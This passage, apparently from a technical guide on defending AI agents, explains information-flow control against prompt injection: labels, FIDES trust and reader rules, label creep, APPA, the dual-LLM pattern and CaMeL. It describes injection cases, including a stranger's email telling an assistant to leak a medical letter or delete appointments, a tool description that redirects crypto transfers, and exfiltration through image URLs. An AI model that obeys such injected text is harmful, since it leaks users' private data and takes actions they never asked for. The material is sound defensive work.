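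| Limit the mail tool to the clinic and the employer | Health folder, calendar and incoming mail to anyone else | 3 |

Both hold even if the stranger's message takes over the model completely, as long as no other tool can do the same job. Pirch and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds one channel restricted can switch to another. A tool for running commands, for example, can usually reach the web too. Ana could also limit what comes in by using a mail tool that returns only messages from the clinic, which would keep the stranger's text out of the context.

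The three remaining flows are from the health folder to the employer, from incoming mail to the clinic, and from incoming mail to the employer. Withholding tools or sources can't remove these flows while the assistant does the whole job in one context, because the booking needs both the health folder and the mail tool, and Ana also wants an email sent to her employer.

### A separate context for each source

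The system can instead split the job across contexts, with a fresh session or a separate agent for each source. This restores the boundary that Android's processes provide. If a session never received the clinic's letter, no injected text can make it reveal the letter, and nobody has to work out which source shaped its output. Pirch and colleagues propose a version of this in which each tool call gets a new context with only the data it needs, and data enters and leaves through defined channels.

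Agents confined to a single app already exist. Google's API for on-device agents lets developers give an agent the functions of its own app as tools. O'Reilly (2026), in *An on-device agent for BikeShare using the ML Kit GenAI agent API*, used it to add a chat with three such tools to an app for finding shared bicycles.

Ana's task spans several sources, so something has to connect the parts. IsolateGPT, a research system for assistants with add-on apps, runs each app in its own isolated environment. Zhu and colleagues describe a trusted hub that plans the work and handles communication between the apps. Sharma and Grossman note that this design isolates the apps' execution but does not manage fine-grained permissions over what each app may reach. If a hub is itself a language model and reads everything the apps return, data from the separate sources still ends up together in its context.

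The component that assigns work to sub-agents also decides what rights each one gets, and injected text could influence that decision. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses this with CapScope, a system for programming agents. CapScope's software sets a ceiling on rights for the whole task before the agent reads any file or tool output. Text that arrives later can't raise the ceiling, and sub-agents can receive only rights within it.

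Ana's job could run as three sessions:

| Session | Reads | Can write to |
|---|---|---|
| Propose dates | Health folder, calendar | Clinic |
| Record the appointment | Incoming mail | Calendar |
| Announce the absence | Calendar | Employer |

No session can now both read a source and send to a destination that may not receive that source's data. The first session combines two sources, but Ana allows her clinic to receive data from both. The split works only if the clinic accepts one of the proposed dates. If it suggests another, the assistant has to reply using what it read in incoming mail, and Ana has not allowed that data to go to the clinic.

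Information can still pass between the sessions, because the second writes the calendar entry that the third reads. If the clinic's reply quotes the earlier email, the diagnosis could still reach Ana's employer through the entry's title. The stranger's message could also reach the third session, as an instruction in the entry's notes. It would do less damage than before, since the third session has only calendar data and can write only to her employer.

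The software could close this path by letting the second session set only a start and end time, under a fixed title such as "Appointment". Ana's employer would still get the one-line email, and neither the diagnosis nor the stranger's instructions would fit into the entry. But this restriction is a flow rule, because it governs what data from her incoming mail may go into her calendar. Someone has to write such a rule for every message that crosses between sessions.

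## Writing a grant as a label on data and a rule on outgoing calls

With Ana's job split into three sessions, someone has to write a rule for every message that crosses between them. Software can derive these rules from her grants if it attaches the grants to the data. A *label* is a tag on a piece of data that records who may receive it or whether its origin is trusted. Ana's permission to read the health folder and send its data to her clinic becomes the label "may reach Ana and the clinic" on everything that comes out of the folder. Before each outgoing call, the software compares the label with the recipients. It doesn't need to know which folder the data came from, so the check also works on text the model has reworded, provided the new text gets the right label.

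### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the mathematics of such labels. Most access controls of the time checked each access as it happened and ignored the paths that several permitted accesses could form together. Denning's model gives every file, variable and user a security class, which corresponds to a label, and specifies which classes may flow into which. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. To be consistent, this relation has to be a *partial order*:

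- Every class may flow into itself.
- If A → B and B → C, then A → C. A program could copy the data in two steps anyway, so a ban on the direct route would achieve nothing.
- If A → B and B → A, then A and B are the same class, because one of them would be redundant.

The order is "partial" because some pairs of labels have no order. Data for Ana and her clinic can't flow into a file for Ana and her employer, and data can't flow the other way either.

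The second condition explains why the diagnosis must not enter Ana's calendar as ordinary calendar data: it could then flow on to her employer.

Data made from several inputs gets the *join* of their labels, which is the least strict label that every input is allowed to flow into. A looser label would drop a restriction on at least one input, and a stricter one would block harmless flows. A finite set of labels ordered by allowed flow, with a join for every pair and a lowest label, is a *lattice*.

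The smallest useful lattice has two labels, unconfidential and confidential, and forbids flow from confidential to unconfidential. Denning's richer example marks records as medical, financial or criminal. Information that combines medical and financial records may flow only into places with both markings. TaintDroid's sets of markings have the same structure.

### Labels that list permitted readers

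Two levels of secrecy can't express Ana's grants, because her clinic may receive health data and her employer may not. Her labels need to list the permitted readers. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, built their labels from such lists. A reader of combined data must have permission to read every input, so the join is the intersection of the lists. Ana's four sources get these labels, if only she and her clinic add documents to the folder and only she adds calendar entries:

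| Source | Permitted readers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Health folder | {Ana, clinic} | Trusted |
| Calendar | {Ana, clinic, employer} | Trusted |
| Incoming mail | {Ana} | Untrusted |
| Web | {Ana} | Untrusted |

An email based on both the health folder and the calendar has the label

{Ana, clinic} ∩ {Ana, clinic, employer} = {Ana, clinic}

The letter may go to the clinic but not to the employer. By default, the label on a model's output is the join of all the labels in its context, so if the letter is in the context, even the one-line email about Thursday can't go to the employer. Once incoming mail enters the same context, the list of permitted recipients shrinks to {Ana}, and the assistant can't write to anyone else.

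With reader lists, the software can also decide what may go into the calendar. Denning distinguishes static from dynamic binding of labels. With static binding, the calendar always has the label {Ana, clinic, employer}, and the software refuses to write anything that one of the three may not read. That keeps out the diagnosis, but also the appointment date from the clinic's reply. With dynamic binding, each entry takes the label of its contents. The assistant can then enter both, but the software blocks the later email to the employer. Either way, someone has to deliberately relax the confidentiality label on the date, which security researchers call *declassification*.

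Myers and Liskov also wanted to settle who may make such an exception. A plain list of readers doesn't show whose consent is missing, so their labels record an owner for each list. In their medical example, researchers use another company's statistics package to analyse patient records. The researchers allow themselves and the company to read the records, while the company allows only itself to read its database, so at first only the company may read the result. The company can lift its own restriction to let the researchers read the result too, but it can't lift theirs.

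### Two rules for outgoing calls

Secrecy labels don't cover the stranger's message, which can do damage without revealing anything. Agents therefore also need an integrity label, which records whether data comes from a trusted origin. *SPA* (2026) traces secrecy labels to Bell and LaPadula's classic model, which bars sensitive data from reaching unauthorised destinations, and integrity labels to Biba's, which bars untrusted data from influencing actions that require trusted input.

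Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine both labels in FIDES, a research system from Microsoft. If any input is untrusted, so is the result. A finer version lists everyone who could have written the data, and joins these lists by union. Before each tool call, ordinary code outside the model can check two rules:

1. **Trust rule.** A consequential call, such as a payment or a deletion, may run only if the call and its arguments come from a trusted context.
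2. **Reader rule.** Data may leave only if every recipient is a permitted reader. If *R* is the set of recipients and *S* the label's list of readers, then *R* ⊆ *S*.

In Ana's case, the rules stop different things:

| What the assistant tries to do | Trust rule alone | Reader rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Send the clinic's letter to the stranger, as his message asks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Delete next week's appointments, as his message asks | Blocks | Allows |
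| Tell the employer the diagnosis, with no untrusted text in the context | Allows | Blocks |
| Propose dates to the clinic, from the health folder and calendar | Allows | Allows |

The reader rule limits where an injected instruction can send data, though it doesn't prevent the injection itself. With the trust rule alone, a forbidden disclosure can happen only in a trusted context, and Costa and colleagues argue that it can then be assumed to be intentional. That assumption is weak in Ana's case, because her assistant might mention the diagnosis in a misguided attempt to be considerate. They also acknowledge that models make harmful mistakes even when all the data is trusted. If a call has to pass both rules, only the email to the clinic goes out.

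A product might not require both rules. In the FIDES tests, an email or chat message had to satisfy only one. Payments, deletions and password changes had to pass a version of the trust rule that ignored the labels of the arguments. Only adding people to a calendar event required both rules. Under the email setting, the stranger couldn't obtain the letter, but the assistant could still tell Ana's employer the diagnosis if the context was trusted. Anyone evaluating a product should find out how it combines the rules for each tool.

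Costa and colleagues tested the rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent running GPT-4o, and with them none did. The rules also reduced the share of tasks the plain agent completed when nobody attacked it, from 75% to 37% in the office environment and from 93% to 20% in Slack. The share didn't fall in travel, where many of the tools could run in an untrusted context.

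The perfect score depended on good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but someone securing a real agent doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use. The researchers also treated tool descriptions as trusted. AgentBound's tests included a time server whose description contained instructions to redirect cryptocurrency transfers, and those instructions would have been labeled trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), which uses the same pair of labels, likewise assumes that the tools' code is trustworthy.

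The guarantee covers explicit flows only. Someone who can see which calls an agent makes, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the private data behind them. According to Costa and colleagues, preventing this would essentially require banning every call with publicly visible effects once the agent has called a tool that may read private data.

### One label for a whole result, or one for each field

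A mail tool can put one label on everything it returns, or a separate label on each message, sender and subject line. If Ana's whole inbox has a single label, the system treats the clinic's reply as strictly as the stranger's message.

FIDES labels individual fields, using small pieces of code around each tool. In a bank transaction, for example, the amount and date can be trusted, but the description cannot, because the other party may have written it. In the tests, FIDES labeled only top-level fields, so a nested record had a single label. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype that sends labels along with MCP tool calls and results. A label can cover a whole message or one argument, such as the text of a chat post.

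Finer labels help only if something keeps the strictly labelled fields out of the planning model's context, because the context's label is the join of the labels of everything in it. They also create more opportunities for mistakes. For example, the code around Ana's calendar might mark every field as trusted because the calendar is hers. If a stranger then sent her an invitation, the title he wrote would be marked as trusted too.

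Ana will notice if a label is too strict, because her assistant will refuse to send a harmless email. But she may not learn that a label is too loose until after a leak, because it causes no error message. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists choosing the granularity of labels as an open research problem, because the tokens in a context don't show where one label should end and the next begin. It suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages or between the websites that text came from.

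### Where the labels come from

Many sources already have an access list that software can turn into a label. For email, the label can list the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send him the reply.

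This method would give the clinic's reply the label {Ana, clinic}, which is looser than Ana's own grant for incoming mail. Her assistant could then reply to accept a different date, which it couldn't do in the three-session design. It would have to read the clinic's reply separately from the stranger's message, because the join of the two labels is {Ana}. Costa and colleagues point out that people may have shared a message more widely than the addresses in its header show, which would make the label stricter than necessary.

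Software can assign trust labels by checking who sent a message. For email, mail servers can use DMARC, a standard that helps them detect forged sender addresses. But a genuine email from the clinic can quote a stranger's text or come from an account that an attacker has taken over. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore warns against automatically trusting data because its origin is authentic. Microsoft and GitHub use a simpler test in GitHub's MCP server, which labels content from private repositories as trusted and content from public ones as untrusted. If an employee copied a hostile bug report into a private repository, it would become trusted.

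Developers can also write labels by hand. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes an experimental version of FIDES in which a developer can label each item a tool returns or set one trust label for the whole tool. Microsoft's launch post, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), said the framework treated data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation instead gives the default as untrusted and public, which the company describes as failing closed. The trust rule does fail closed, but if a developer forgets to label the tool that opens Ana's health folder, her medical letters count as public and the reader rule lets the agent send them to anyone.

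The framework has three documented confidentiality levels, "public", "private" and "user identity", and each outgoing tool can have a maximum level. A single maximum for Ana's mail tool can't allow an email to her clinic while blocking the same email to her employer.

Having a language model write the labels would save the most work. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated clinic with 105 documents and 24 people. Ordinary code decided who could open each document from its label and the requester's role. When the researchers wrote the labels, the code made the intended decision for all 2,520 pairs of person and document.

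The researchers then had six models write the labels, in seven configurations. The models assigned the right sensitivity level to 78–86% of documents, but the weakest configuration got the list of permitted roles right for only 23%. Some of these errors may reflect choices the clinic could reasonably have made differently, since a document's text doesn't determine who should read it. But the models were also inconsistent, whether or not the researchers' own labels were right. When the researchers asked for labels five times in identical words, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the configuration, so a patient's privacy would depend on which run the clinic kept. Larger models, more reasoning and majority votes did not solve the problem.

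### Who actually receives a call

The reader rule needs the set *R* of actual recipients, and the address in a tool call may not reveal it, because an email can copy in other people or go to a mailing list. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, requires an operation to declare every actual recipient, since authorising only the main one isn't enough.

For chat channels, Microsoft's prototype fetches the current members just before the agent posts a message. If any of them are not permitted readers, it can ask the user whether to reveal the message to them. However, the sample policy checks trust first and allows any post from a trusted context without checking the members. FIDES used the same either-or rule for email.

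Some recipients don't appear in a list of people. When an app displays an image from a web address, it sends a request to the server at that address, so an attacker can extract private data by getting a model to put it in the address. Microsoft suggests treating links to unapproved sites as public channels. In the FIDES tests, any message that contained an untrusted link also failed the reader rule. If Ana has shared her calendar with colleagues, each entry the assistant writes there also goes to them, regardless of how she has labeled the calendar.

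If the software misses a recipient, data leaks even though every label is correct. If it counts too many recipients, for example by treating a private channel as open to the whole company, it blocks messages that everyone in the channel is allowed to read.

### What a source and a recipient leave out

Ana's rule can permit or block the wrong calls even when the labels and recipients are correct. Suppose her health folder also contains a letter from a psychotherapist. Her label allows the assistant to send it to the clinic while booking a knee examination, although the clinic doesn't need it. Her employer may also need a doctor's note for her sick leave, but the label forbids the assistant from sending it.

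*Contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, explains both errors. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Thornton and colleagues list five parameters that have to fit: whom the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the *transmission principle*, or the terms on which it is shared. Ana's label covers the recipient, and the folder roughly indicates the type of information.

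Bagdasaryan (2025) makes the same point about actions in *Contextual Agent Security*. Whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email contains, why the user wants to delete it, and whether the account is for work or private use. He argues that hand-written policies and phone permissions were good enough for programs that acted in a narrow range of situations, but general agents act in a wider range. Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, from October 2026, also starts from contextual integrity and treats designing agents that follow such norms as an open research problem.

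Labels can include more of these parameters. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) ties labels to the person the data is about and adds functions that check ownership and consent. In Ana's folder, these labels could separate her own letters from her child's.

Thornton and colleagues' label has fields for the subject, the type of information, the permitted roles and the transmission principle. Their code also requires a relationship between the requester and the patient, so a doctor can open the records of assigned patients but not those of every patient in the clinic. A doctor acting in an administrative capacity gets no access through the medical role. The code implements the transmission principle through the role and relationship checks instead of evaluating it separately, and the field records which principle those checks implement.

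Purpose is harder to add. Thornton and colleagues keep the text of a request out of the access decision so that no wording can get someone more data. An agent could take the purpose from Ana's own request and fix it before reading anything else, much as CapScope sets a ceiling on rights. Her label would then allow health data to reach the clinic "to book an appointment". But someone still has to decide which letters in the folder a booking requires. If Ana decides, she has to sort her folder by purpose in advance, and if a model decides, its errors become part of the enforced policy.

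## Carrying labels through the model, and how they spread

Ana's files, messages and calendar entries have labels, but her assistant rarely sends the items themselves. It sends text that the model wrote after reading them, and this text has no label. The software has to assign one before it can check the recipients.

The safe default is to label each output with the join of all the labels in the context, as if the output contained every input. Outputs usually don't contain every input, but a looser label is safe only if the software can determine that some input had no effect. It can't determine this from outside the model, so Costa and colleagues use the default in FIDES.

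The idea predates language models. Operating systems built for information-flow control gave a running program one *floating label*, which became stricter whenever the program read something with a stricter label. *From Fine- to Coarse-Grained Dynamic Information Flow Control and Back* (2022) traces the technique to systems from 2006 and 2008. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) then applied it to Haskell programs through a library called LIO. LIO also lets a programmer set a *clearance* in advance, which limits how strict the label may become. In an agent, the context takes the place of the running program.

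### The loop, step by step

Costa and colleagues add labels to the agent loop roughly as follows, where L is the label of the context and ⊔ is the join.

```
context = instructions + user's request
L = label of the context          (trusted, anyone may read)

repeat:
    output = model(context)       (output gets label L)
    if output is an answer to the user: finish
    if the call breaks a rule for label L: block it and stop
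    result = run the tool
    M = L ⊔ labels of all data the tool may read
    label the result, and anything the tool wrote, with M
    add the call and the result to the context
    L = L ⊔ M
```

Suppose Ana's assistant opens the health folder. The result gets the label {Ana, clinic}, and the context takes on the same label when the result is added. The model's next output, including its choice of tool and each argument, inherits this label. If the output is an email to Ana's employer, the check fails because the label doesn't include the employer, and the mail tool doesn't run. Hostile text in the context can change which call the model proposes, but not the label on that call.

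In this version, a failed check ends the run. Costa and colleagues instead returned an error message to the model in their tests, so that it could try something else.

Microsoft's Agent Framework checks each call against the most restrictive combination of the labels on everything the model has read in the run. GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent for the command line, has an experimental mode that keeps one context label in the same way. Microsoft's documentation describes a dry-run setting for the Agent Framework that lets developers see which calls the rule would stop. The setting tracks labels and records those calls in the audit log without blocking them.

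The plain loop checks a call against the label the context has before the call, which is too early for a tool that reads and sends data in one step. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that opens a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. The context contains nothing secret before the call, so the check passes, and the label becomes stricter only after the email has been sent. The paper's system for enforcing labels, also called APPA, first combines the context's label with the one the tool's developer has declared for its data, then checks the call against the combined label. It checks again when the tool returns, in case the data's actual label is stricter than the declared one.

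### What the loop guarantees

Costa and colleagues aim for *explicit secrecy*, which roughly means that the agent doesn't copy private data to someone who isn't allowed to have it. *Noninterference* is stronger, requiring that private data make no difference to what that person can observe.

The formal definitions differ in whether they hold the agent's steps fixed. Let *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ mean that two versions of the data differ only in their private parts. Let *g* be the effect of the steps the agent took in one run, and let *F* be the effect of the whole agent, which may take different steps on different data.

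- **Explicit secrecy:** if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).
- **Noninterference:** if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *F*(*d*₁) ≈ *F*(*d*₂).

An app that sends a 1 if the phone is in Paris and a 0 otherwise satisfies explicit secrecy, because the step it runs in Paris, "send 1", has the same effect whatever the coordinates are. But it violates noninterference, because the recipient would get a 0 if the phone were in Lyon.

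Ana's assistant could leak in a similar way. Suppose a tool opens the sick-leave form on her employer's website and takes no arguments. If the assistant opens the form only when the clinic's letter recommends time off, the employer's server records the visit, and the reader rule has no argument to check. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES's tracking on 40 scenarios in which data only influenced the agent's actions, and the tracking missed 23.

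Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would leave their agent able to do little after reading private data. They point out that TaintDroid and web browsers make the same compromise, and they argue that explicit secrecy is enough to stop most practical prompt injections.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), however, presents a small programming language for agents and proves noninterference for every program in it, including programs that a model writes during the run. The proof is written in Lean, so a computer can check it. Every value in the language has a label, and the label of the conversation with the model is the join of the labels of all messages sent to it. Decisions have labels too, so code that runs only because of a secret carries the secret's label. *SPA* applies the same rule to every step inside a branch or loop of an agent's plan.

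In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program tells the model that *x* is false. Then, only if a secret is true, it tells the model to set *x* to true. Asking the model for *x* would reveal the secret. The interpreter stops the program at the second message, because whether that message appears in the public conversation depends on the secret.

Under the theorem, an outsider can still learn something from whether a program finishes. For two versions of the secret, the distributions of what the outsider sees differ by at most the average of the program's probabilities of not finishing under each version.

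Garby and colleagues also built an agent in this language and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the model Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 75% of runs without attacks. The model writes its program and tests it against a simulated bank before real data can make any label stricter. The program may also endorse some data, deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted. A separate theorem covers the guarantee for secrets, so endorsement doesn't weaken it. Without endorsement, the agent completed 62.5% of runs, but with only 48 runs of 16 tasks, the difference is within the margin of error.

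Costa and colleagues' objection to noninterference therefore applies mainly to agents like Ana's, which choose each call after reading the result of the last one. An agent that chooses its whole program beforehand loses much less by enforcing this stronger property.

### What the guarantee depends on

Even explicit secrecy holds only if the labels are correct, the tools behave as declared, and the software checks every call that can send data out.

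A wrong label at the source spreads to everything the model derives from the data. Microsoft's framework treats the result of an unlabelled tool as public, whereas APPA marks it as unknown and lets the agent keep working with it. If an outgoing call depends on the missing label, a procedure the developer registered in advance must determine it, or APPA blocks the call.

The loop also needs a complete list of what each tool may read and write. If Ana's calendar tool returns the emails attached to an invitation, but its developer declared only calendar data, the emails get the calendar's looser label. Costa and colleagues take such declarations as given.

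Their loop doesn't check requests to the model or answers to the user, because they assume that outsiders can observe neither. But unless the model runs on Ana's own device, every request sends the letter to the company that operates the model, and her labels don't restrict that company. They also don't account for what outsiders could learn from timing or the size of network packets. A product may also leave some tools without rules. According to Microsoft, the experimental mode of GitHub Copilot CLI has rules only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server.

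Code that runs outside the label checks can also leak secrets. Garby and colleagues found this in CaMeL, a research system in which a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it with label checks. Whether the interpreter blocks a program can depend on a secret, such as whether an account balance exceeds some amount. That reveals one bit, which most systems of this kind tolerate. But the loop that restarts a failed program is ordinary Python outside the interpreter and carries no labels. An attacker could cause repeated restarts and extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

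### How one letter blocks an unrelated email

Suppose Ana's calendar contains an appointment on Tuesday at three, which she entered herself. She asks her assistant to send the clinic a question about its letter, and to tell her employer: "I am away on Tuesday at three." That sentence depends only on the calendar, which her employer may see. Under the reader rule, whether the assistant can send it depends on what else it has read by then:

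| In the context | Permitted readers of the next output | Email to clinic | Email to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| + calendar | {Ana, clinic, employer} | Allowed | Allowed |
| + health folder | {Ana, clinic} | Allowed | Blocked |
| + incoming mail | {Ana} | Blocked | Blocked |

The software lets the assistant email the user's employer before the assistant opens the health folder, but blocks an identical email afterward.

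*Label creep* is the spread of strict labels until they block harmless actions too. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) describes it in ordinary programs. Once a program has read a secret, it can't write the number 42 to a public channel, even if the number has nothing to do with the secret. *Sightline* (2026) tries to reduce label creep by estimating which inputs shaped an output. It counts a label as creep only if the label comes from an input that did not flow into the output. This excludes correct blocks, such as stopping an email that mentions Ana's diagnosis. In *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES's tracking raised an alarm in 94 of 140 scenarios in which the data had not reached the outgoing call.

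Kravchenko and colleagues prove that reading more data can't clear a block that the label caused, because a read can remove names from the list of permitted readers but can't add any. They also show that the label can change only a limited number of times. With three possible readers and two levels of trust, it can become stricter at most four times.

Strict labels can also outlast the context, because the loop labels whatever a tool writes. If the assistant enters Thursday's follow-up appointment after reading incoming mail, the entry gets the label {Ana}. If a new session then fetches that week and the calendar tool puts a single label on all of it, the assistant can't tell Ana's employer about Tuesday either, even though nobody has opened the health folder in that session.

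Microsoft acknowledges that its rule can be too conservative, since one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops it. The company is considering labeling each message separately, or loosening labels when the software compacts the context. The second option would be risky, since private facts can remain in the compacted context.

### Simulating label creep across several agents

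Dividing a task among agents gives each its own context, and a strict label in one context doesn't affect the others until the agents communicate. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how much label creep this prevents. They used a simulation without any LLM, so they could run millions of variations.

Each simulated task is a random set of 4 to 20 tool calls, some of which need the results of others. The researchers generated over 9,000 such tasks and distributed the calls randomly among the agents, usually five. Some calls introduce a strict label. An agent that receives strict data keeps the strict label from then on and attaches it to everything it sends.

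The agents formed one of four standard networks or one of five random ones. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other directly. In a ring, each has two neighbours. A star sends everything through a central orchestrator, and a hierarchy puts managers between the agents and a supervisor. For comparison, the researchers added an ideal network for each task, with direct links only where one agent needed another's result.

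They measured the loss of usefulness as

loss = tool calls that introduce or run under a strict label / all tool calls

Ana's two emails show how the layout of an agent network affects the spread of labels. Suppose one agent reads her health folder, another reads her calendar, and a third writes to her employer. In a star network, the health agent's report gives the orchestrator the label {Ana, clinic}. When the orchestrator then forwards Tuesday's appointment, the third agent gets that label too and can't send the email. If the calendar agent contacts the third agent directly, the appointment arrives with only the calendar's label.

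In the simulation, when 4 of 20 calls introduced a strict label, the star network's loss was about 5 percentage points higher than the ideal network's, the hierarchy's was 4 points higher, and the ring's was 3. The mesh did as well as the ideal. Loss tended to be lower in denser networks, meaning those with a larger share of the possible links, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and loss. Because this covers only nine networks, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its exact strength. The direction fits the mechanism, since data passes through fewer agents in a dense network.

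Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 also reduced the loss, because each additional context isolates some of the data. But the researchers assume that someone has to monitor every link, and going from 5 to 20 agents increases the number of links in a mesh from 10 to 190. A random network that includes each possible link with 30% probability needs about 70% fewer links than a mesh and performed nearly as well.

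Grouping the sensitive tools in a few agents lowered the loss in every network. A company could, for example, have a single agent for all its banking data. The gap between the sparse networks and the ideal one widened, though, because grouping helped the ideal network more.

No arrangement prevented the loss entirely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't do so and that agents also need ways to relax labels. Part of this result follows from their definition of loss, which includes any call that introduces a strict label. If 10 of 20 calls do this, the loss is at least 50% in any network. A call under a strict label may also be permissible, like Ana's email to her clinic, so the percentages measure how far strict labels spread, not how many tasks would fail.

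The simulation has no declassification, so labels can only become stricter. It also has just two labels, whereas Ana's reader lists can allow an email to one person and block it to another. The simulation runs calls in a random order, subject to their dependencies, but a real agent could learn to write to Ana's employer before opening the health folder. A simulated agent that only forwards data always takes on the data's label, even though an agent could pass a message on without reading it.

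### Containing a strict read

LIO can keep reading strictly labeled data from affecting the rest of a program. The toLabeled operation runs part of the program in a separate context and then restores the old label. The result stays wrapped in its own, stricter label.

APPA does something similar for agents. The assistant can start a child branch, which is a temporary copy of its context. The branch begins with the same label because it contains everything the assistant has already read. Ana's assistant could read the calendar, open the health folder in a branch, write to the clinic from there and discard the branch. The main context would keep the calendar's label, so the email about Tuesday could still go to her employer. If the branch returned the text of the letter, the main context would take on the letter's label.

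Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 simulated office tasks with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent completed 88% of runs with all of APPA's mechanisms and 56.5% without child branches. No attack succeeded in either case.

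## Keeping private and untrusted data out of the planning model

APPA keeps the clinic's letter out of the main context by having a child branch, a temporary copy of the agent, read it. Often the planning model doesn't need to read the letter at all. To forward a document, it only has to produce a call that names the recipient and refers to the document.

The software can store each tool result in a *variable*, a named slot in its own memory, and add only the name to the context. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send the newest letter in her health folder to her clinic. The software stores the letter as #letter, and the planning model produces a call to the mail tool with the clinic as recipient and "#letter" as the body. Before the tool runs, ordinary code replaces the name with the text and checks whether the text's label allows that recipient. The letter never enters the context, so the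 context keeps its loose label and the assistant can still write to Ana's employer about Tuesday.

Variables also let parts of a single tool call have different labels. The choice of tool and recipient has the context's label, while the body has the letter's label. A rule can therefore require the recipient to come from a trusted context but still allow a body from a web page.

### The dual-LLM pattern

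Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant made of two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's requests and calls tools, so it is the planning model. The *quarantined model* has no tools and does all the reading of untrusted text. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the parts work together like this:

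1. The planning model outputs a call that fetches the email and names the result $VAR1.
2. The controller runs the call and stores the email under that name.
3. The planning model outputs a request to the quarantined model: "Summarize this: $VAR1".
4. The controller fills in the email, runs the quarantined model and stores its summary as $VAR2. It tells the planning model only that the summary is ready.
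5. The planning model outputs a reply that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller shows the user the summary in its place.

Hostile text in the email can corrupt the summary, but the model that reads the email can't call a tool. An injected instruction can make this quarantined model repeat it in the summary, so the summary is as untrustworthy as the email, and the controller must never pass it to the planning model. Willison made an exception for cases where the quarantined model only sorts a text into one of several fixed categories, since the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on.

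Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets raw text reach the planning model. It also doesn't protect users from what they read on the screen. An attacker could use a manipulated summary to ask them to paste a scrambled copy of their own data into a website that promises a funny picture.

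### CaMeL writes the program before any data arrives

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a gap in the pattern. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address and the document's name from the meeting notes. Anyone who can write in the notes can get it to return a different address, and the controller then sends the document there. The planning model's steps stay the same, because the attacker has changed only a value that they use.

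Their system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking labels through the variables. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program, labels each value with its source and who may read it, and passes these labels on to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the call against a rule. Bob's address comes from the notes, so a rule requiring a trusted recipient holds the email until the user approves it, unless the user's rules already list the address.

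The planning model finishes the program before the agent reads anything, so no email or web page can add a step. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity. If the program contains branches, though, untrusted data may still determine which one runs.

This order of work also keeps private data from the company that operates the planning model, which labels don't do. In the plain loop, every call to the model sends Ana's letter to that company. Under CaMeL, the company receives only Ana's request, and a smaller quarantined model could read the letter on her own device.

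The drawback is that the planning model must write a program to parse results it has never seen, so developers must document the exact format of everything a tool returns. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to two benchmarks before CaMeL completed a reasonable share of the tasks.

### FIDES hides only what would tighten the label

FIDES keeps the ordinary loop, in which the planning model picks one tool call at a time, and hides as little data from that model as possible. When a tool returns a result, the software compares the label ℓ of each part with the context's label *L*. If ℓ → *L*, adding the part can't make the context's label stricter, so the part stays visible. Otherwise, the software moves the part into a variable. For a bank transaction, the planning model would see the amount, the date, and a variable's name instead of the description.

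The planning model has two further tools for working with variables. The first, "inspect", adds a variable's content to the context, which then takes on the content's label. The second sends a question and some chosen variables to a quarantined model, and stores the answer in a new variable under the join of all the labels involved. CaMeL's planning model can't open a value halfway through a task because it has already written its program by then. In FIDES, the planning model may open any variable, and the rules then limit what it can do.

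### Answers of a fixed type

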